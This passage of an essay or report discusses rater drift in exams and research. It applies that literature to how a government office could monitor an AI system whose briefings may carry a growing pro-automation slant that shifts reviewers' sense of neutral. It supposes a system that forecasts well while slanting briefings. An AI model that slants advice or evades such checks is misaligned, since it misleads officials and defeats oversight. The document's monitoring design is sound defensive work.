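Exam boards and psychologists have worried about drift in raters' judgement for decades. *Problems in Stabilizing the Judgment Process* (Quellmalz, 1980) distinguishes drift within a session, when a marker gradually departs from the agreed criteria, from drift between sessions, when markers apply the criteria differently. An office would have to watch for both, since a reviewer might be stricter on Friday afternoon than on Monday morning and also more lenient in December than in January.

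In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) measured how consistently experts judge the same thing over time. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two rounds, usually a few weeks apart. Most of the ideas came from an AI system, but one was written by people and appeared in both rounds, which the researchers weren't told in advance. Its average rating rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01), so the rise could have been due to chance.

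Individual ratings moved much more than the average. Their reliability was 0.59, where 1 would mean perfect consistency, and Zhang and colleagues calculated that a change of less than about 4.4 points in one person's rating might be just noise. The researchers' priorities were more stable, and they gave originality, feasibility and the other criteria much the same importance in both rounds.

Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned the AI system to the first set of ratings. Its ideas then seemed to improve, but the gain disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the change in the repeated idea's rating. Developers who retrained a briefing system in the spring could likewise wrongly take higher marks in the summer as proof that it had become fairer. The adjustment is uncertain, however, because subtracting such a noisy change could also hide a real improvement.

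Large testing programmes report smaller effects. According to Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, markers became slightly stricter on short English answers over several rounds of a test. On essays, they became stricter about some qualities and moderately more lenient about others. The total effect on a student's result was less than one point, on scales between 432 and 582 points long. The company scores tests for a living, so it has an interest in this finding, but trained markers under constant supervision plausibly drift very little on average.

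But averages can hide changes in individuals. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed markers of a national English writing exam from 2002 to 2014 and found that neither their strictness nor their consistency was stable. Evidence from other fields is mixed. *Assessing the inter- & intra-reliability of a customised volleyball performance analysis system* found no drift among observers who coded matches over nine months, but cites a study of athletes' behaviour that found drift after a week. Perhaps serves are easier to judge consistently than essays or behaviour.

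None of these judges faced a steady push in one direction. Exam scripts come from thousands of students who want different things, while one system writes all of the office's briefings. The exam results therefore probably understate what a slant could do. The closest evidence on such a push comes from the experiment on judging faces with a biased AI system, but it didn't involve professional reviewers or written text, so it gives no value for λ or k.

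Drift in a reviewer's judgement is also hard to tell from a real change in what she is judging. *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* notes this problem in earlier studies of clinical exams, where examiners seemed to become more lenient as an exam went on, but the students might have been getting better. If a reviewer gives fewer "for" marks each month, either her judgement is drifting or the system is becoming fairer.

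### Yardsticks that the briefings can't have moved

To tell these explanations apart, the office needs a standard of comparison that the briefings under review can't have influenced. There are several candidates, each with a different weakness.

To check whether markers' standards have shifted, exam boards usually have current markers re-score a sample of answers from an earlier exam. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) describe this practice, called trend scoring, in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*. The office could do the same by adding a few briefings from before the system arrived to each week's pile, with dates and authors removed. If reviewers now rate these briefings as less favourable to automation than they were rated originally, the reviewers' idea of neutral has probably moved.

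In week 100 of the growing-slant example, reviewers see a gap of only 1 point, but when they re-score old briefings, their scores are 9 points lower than before. If they are as inconsistent as Zhang's researchers, re-scoring about 80 old briefings would be enough to detect that fall. After one year, when the fall is 4.2 points, they would need to re-score about 360, which would take 60 hours at ten minutes each. After six months they would need more than 2,000, so the method is better at finding large drift than at giving an early warning.

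The choice of old briefings to re-score also matters. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess warn in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* that the statistical methods commonly used for re-scored papers assume the wrong sampling model. A simpler mistake is to re-score only the briefings that originally seemed most slanted, since some of them got extreme scores by luck. With a reliability of 0.59, a group that first scored 10 points above average would score only about 6 above it the next time, even if the reviewers' standards had not changed. The office should therefore choose old briefings at random.

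Old standards also become outdated. A briefing from three years ago that called automatic sorting "untested" may have been fair at the time. If the method has worked well since, a sensible reviewer might now find the same briefing too negative, and her new score would reflect what she has learned. The office can reduce this problem by keeping each old briefing with its source file and asking reviewers to judge it only against that file, or by choosing subjects where little has changed.

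People who have never read the system's briefings can also check the reviewers' judgement. In *Good role models?*, a study of how parents brush their teeth, a second coder went through ten of the same videos without seeing the first coder's results, and this was enough to reveal that one observer had drifted. Outsiders also show roughly what an official might think without the briefings, which is the closest the office can get to Carroll and colleagues' comparison with a system that does nothing.

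Outsiders' judgement also starts to shift once they begin reviewing. If they absorb a tenth of the gap each week, like the reviewers in the example, they will absorb about a third of a steady slant in four weeks. The office could replace them every month, and eight people who each marked four weeks of briefings would cover about 1,300 briefings. But new reviewers bring their own ideas of neutral, so each should also mark some of the same briefings as the others. Outsiders may also know too little about a subject, such as a rail dispute, to notice what is missing from a note on it. And if other departments use the same AI system, it may be hard to find an official who has never read its output.

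Reviewers can check forecasts against outcomes, such as whether a project finished by June, which don't depend on the reviewers' opinions. They only have to write down in advance what counts as finished, because otherwise a sympathetic official could decide in July that a half-working service was good enough. The briefings can still affect the outcomes, though. A minister who reads optimistic notes about a project may give it more money and staff, and so make the optimistic forecast come true.

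The larger weakness is that no later event can show what a briefing should have included, so a system could make excellent forecasts and still slant the rest of the briefing.

Software can provide a stable standard for comparison. *Using Automated Scoring as a Trend Score* (Trapani, Bridgeman and Breyer, 2014) evaluated whether an automated essay marker could help keep scores stable over time on the Graduate Record Examination, a test for applicants to graduate schools. An office could similarly keep a separately built AI system, stop its developers from updating it, and have it write drafts from the same files as the system that writes the briefings. The separate system would never see those briefings, so they wouldn't change it.

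But if the second system has picked up half of the first one's slant from similar training text, their drafts differ by only half the slant, and the office needs four times as many drafts to detect it. The calculation is the same as the one for λ, with the second system in place of the drifting reviewer. Replacing the second system with a newer one could make detection harder, since the newer one's training text might include published documents that drew on the first system's briefings.

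Keeping the old version avoids that, but the model again becomes outdated. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) trained several kinds of model on people's past judgements and tested them on later ones. For one group of participants, the models became less accurate over time in three of four settings. Without updates, a model will also lack information about recent laws or services, and may leave out a new fact simply because it lacks the background needed to recognise why the fact matters.

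These yardsticks fail in different ways, so the office learns most when their results differ. Suppose the reviewers now score old briefings 5 points lower than before. If outsiders agree with the original scores, the reviewers have probably drifted. If the outsiders also score them 5 points lower, either standards have changed for good reasons or the slant has reached the outsiders by another route. The office should look at forecasts before deciding which.

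The office should score a few hundred old briefings before the system writes its first one. An old briefing is a good baseline only if someone scored it before they began reading the system's output.
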